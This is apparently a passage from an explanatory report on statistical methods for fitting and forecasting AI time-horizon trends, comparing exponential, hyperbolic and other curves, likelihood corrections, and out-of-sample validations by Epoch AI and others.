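The result depends on the trend's start date. The faster growth that began with reasoning models in late 2024 has an age T of less than two years, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is slightly more than half. The rule is a useful check on forecasts that place the turning point at the present, but it can't replace evidence about what limits growth. It also doesn't give the growth rate, which is needed to forecast a date.

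### Scoring all the curves on one scale

The simplest remedy is to fit every curve to the same quantity and measure all the errors on the same scale. The table shows these fits for the five-model series from METR's enlarged task set. The hyperbola's q is fixed at 2, which leaves it with two free parameters, the same number as the exponential.

| Curve | Fit | Squared error, minutes² | Squared error of the logs |
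|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Log | 2,028 | 0.175 |
| Exponential | Direct | 1,321 | 0.212 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | Log | About 30,000 | 1.12 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | Direct | 2,630 | 3.2 |

The errors in each column are comparable only between curves fitted to minimise that error. Among the direct fits, the exponential's error in minutes is half the hyperbola's, and among the log fits, its error is less than a sixth of the hyperbola's. Comparing curves fitted by different methods, 2,028 against 2,630, makes the hyperbola look more competitive than it is.

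The fitting method also changes when the hyperbola reaches an infinite horizon: April 2026 with the log fit and early October 2026 with the direct fit. The log fit's curve has to pass close to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, so it must bend sharply to reach the later values. The direct fit puts GPT-4 at nearly 20 minutes, which is a small error in minutes, so its curve can bend more gently.

When the two scales disagree about which shape is better, the choice should depend on what the fit is for. For threshold dates, the log scale is usually the right one, because a curve that is too low by half is one doubling time late whether the level is 10 minutes or 10 hours. How far a 30-minute error shifts the date depends on the level. A curve that gives 40 minutes instead of 10 is two doubling times early, while one that gives 10.5 hours instead of 10 is about ten days early at the growth rates fitted here.

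#### Comparing likelihoods

Analysts who compare noise models as well as curves typically use the likelihood or a criterion built from it, such as the BIC. Comparing a log fit with a direct fit this way requires a further correction, because the log fit gives a probability density for ln y and the direct fit gives one for y, and the two have different units.

A small interval dy around y corresponds to an interval dy/y on the log scale. The density of y is therefore the density of ln y divided by y. Multiplying over all the points and taking logs gives

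log-likelihood for y = log-likelihood for ln y − Σ ln y

The last term is known as the Jacobian correction. For normal residuals, the uncorrected log-likelihood of a least-squares fit is

−(n/2)·(ln(2πS/n) + 1)

where S is the sum of squared residuals on the scale of the fit. The next table applies both formulas to the two exponential fits of the five models, with the horizons measured in three different units. Higher values are better.

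| Unit | Log fit, uncorrected | Log fit, corrected | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1.3 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Hours | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Eight-hour days | 1.3 | 10.9 | 9.8 |

Without the Jacobian correction, the log fit appears to win by 22 in log-likelihood when the horizons are in minutes, win by 2 when they are in hours, and lose by more than 8 when they are in working days. These differences are meaningless, because a valid comparison can't depend on the choice of units. With the correction, the log fit is ahead by about 1 in every unit, so the data are almost three times as probable under multiplicative noise as under additive noise. That is weak evidence, since there are only five points. Changing the units is an easy way to test whether someone has forgotten the correction.

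### Predicting models that the fit has not seen

Curves with more parameters can fit noise in past data, so a closer fit doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested curves on later models than those used to fit them. The four capability measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the natural logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

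Epoch AI used unweighted least squares to fit eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. The time horizons were already in logs, so a straight line meant that the horizon in hours grew exponentially, and an exponential curve meant that it grew double-exponentially. Epoch AI fitted and scored every curve for a given measure on the same scale, which avoids the error in the earlier comparisons.

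The test worked as follows:

1. Fit a curve using only the models released before an early cut-off, which was January 2024 for METR's horizons.
2. Predict the later models and record the errors at several distances, with six months as the main one.
3. Add the next observation to the fitted data and repeat.
4. Average the errors and compare the curves.

Epoch AI used expanding-window validation. It chose the six-month forecast distance in advance, so it could not pick the one that gave the most striking result. It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another filled in values for the days between records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

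On every measure except WeirdML V2, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was about two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, conditions that developers have not trained for. But the test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

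This result could plausibly explain the August 2025 dispute. If growth in METR's horizons switched from one exponential to a faster one in late 2024, a single exponential fitted to the whole period would underestimate the newer growth rate, and a hyperbola could fit the speed-up. The hyperbola and the second exponential would still give different forecasts, because the hyperbola's growth rate keeps rising while the exponential's stays constant.

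Epoch AI's ranking is not decisive, though. Epoch AI tested its stability by leaving out single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checking whether another curve then ranked first. On each of the three accelerating measures, several other curves that bend upwards also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight. An analyst in early 2024 did not know that reasoning models were coming and could not have drawn a second line for them. The validation shows that the pair predicts well once the second line has begun. That makes it useful for forecasting the next six months, but not for predicting the next change of slope.

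The choice of curves also matters. None of the eight has a ceiling, and Epoch AI constrained several to bend only upwards. The study is good evidence of a past acceleration, but it was not designed to test the plateau that Ge and colleagues proposed.

### Four shapes with nearly equal support

Even a careful comparison can leave several curve shapes plausible. The online analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* replaced METR's two separate fits with one Bayesian model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability, each task's difficulty and the growth of ability over time. In this model, tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty, whereas METR's curve treats them as equally hard.

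The analysis modelled the growth of ability with four curve shapes. The first was a straight line on the ability scale, which corresponds to a time horizon that grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). The others were a quadratic, which bends upwards; a power law, which can bend either way but bent upwards when fitted to the data; and a saturating curve, which has a ceiling.

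The four curves had almost the same accuracy on the task results. Their log-likelihood scores for predicting left-out observations were within about 6 points of each other, but their forecasts for a 50% time horizon were much further apart.

| Growth of ability | Average date for one month (95% interval) | Average date for 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
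| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from AI Futures, a forecasting group, which associates it with AI that can automate coding. The choice between a straight line and a quadratic moves the forecast date by ten months for the one-month threshold and by two years and seven months for the 125-year threshold. The saturating curve gives no date for the 125-year threshold.

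These one-month dates are not directly comparable with those elsewhere. A time horizon that starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and doubles every 4.3 months reaches 167 hours in about September 2027, a year before the straight line's date in the table. The analysis may have counted a month as about 720 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours, which would explain most of the difference.

Leaving out single observations is also an easier test than Epoch AI's. The fitted data still contain other results from the same period, often from the same AI model, so a curve that describes the past well can score well even if it forecasts badly. Similar scores therefore show that the data are insufficient to choose between the four shapes, not that all four are equally likely to be right.

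The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, the range of values considered plausible before seeing the data, and the data then narrow or shift that range. Here the data barely changed the prior for the date at which the curve becomes infinite, so a singularity date from such a fit mostly reflects the initial assumption.

A METR researcher replied that the comparison had left out the models from before 2023, and guessed that over the full period a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit best. Adding the older models brought the four scores even closer together, to within about 3 points, but it introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The analysis did not test two joined lines, the shape Epoch AI's results would suggest.

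The published intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. At 80% reliability, the definition of the horizon affects the forecast date about as much as the shape of the curve does. Under the straight line, a model reaches 80% success on a month-long task of average difficulty in February 2029. It reaches an average success rate of 80% across all month-long tasks, including unusually hard ones, in October 2030. METR's own 80% horizons lie between the values given by these two definitions.

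#### A measure that can become infinite

The shape of the trend can also depend on the definition of a time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI models with the people METR hired, whose success rate also falls as tasks get longer. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. By this measure, GPT-5's horizon is 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon.

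This version of the horizon can become infinite. The formula for the crossing point divides by the difference between the slopes of the AI and human success curves. When the AI's slope matches the human one, the curves no longer cross and the AI is better at every task length. METR's 50% horizon has no such reason to become infinite, because that would require a model whose success rate stopped falling as tasks got longer.

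The analysis used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare a hyperbola with an exponential on both measures. Like the BIC, the AIC penalises extra parameters. The analysis converted the AIC scores into weights that add up to 1.

| Measure | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Horizon relative to people | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The near tie in the first row agrees with the Bayesian analysis. The second row is less conclusive than it looks, because its weights exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, according to the analysis, are sensitive to which models are included. Under the hyperbola from the same analysis, AI would outperform METR's human baseline at every task length from September 2026. If people succeeded on 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of the estimated 22%, the date would be April 2027.

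An addendum reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, already roughly matched the slope of the human curve. METR considers that baseline weak, because its participants had little incentive to finish long tasks, and the curve has to be extended far beyond the tasks people attempted. An infinite horizon on this measure would therefore mean that a model had overtaken an extrapolation of those participants' results, which is much easier than completing software projects of any length.
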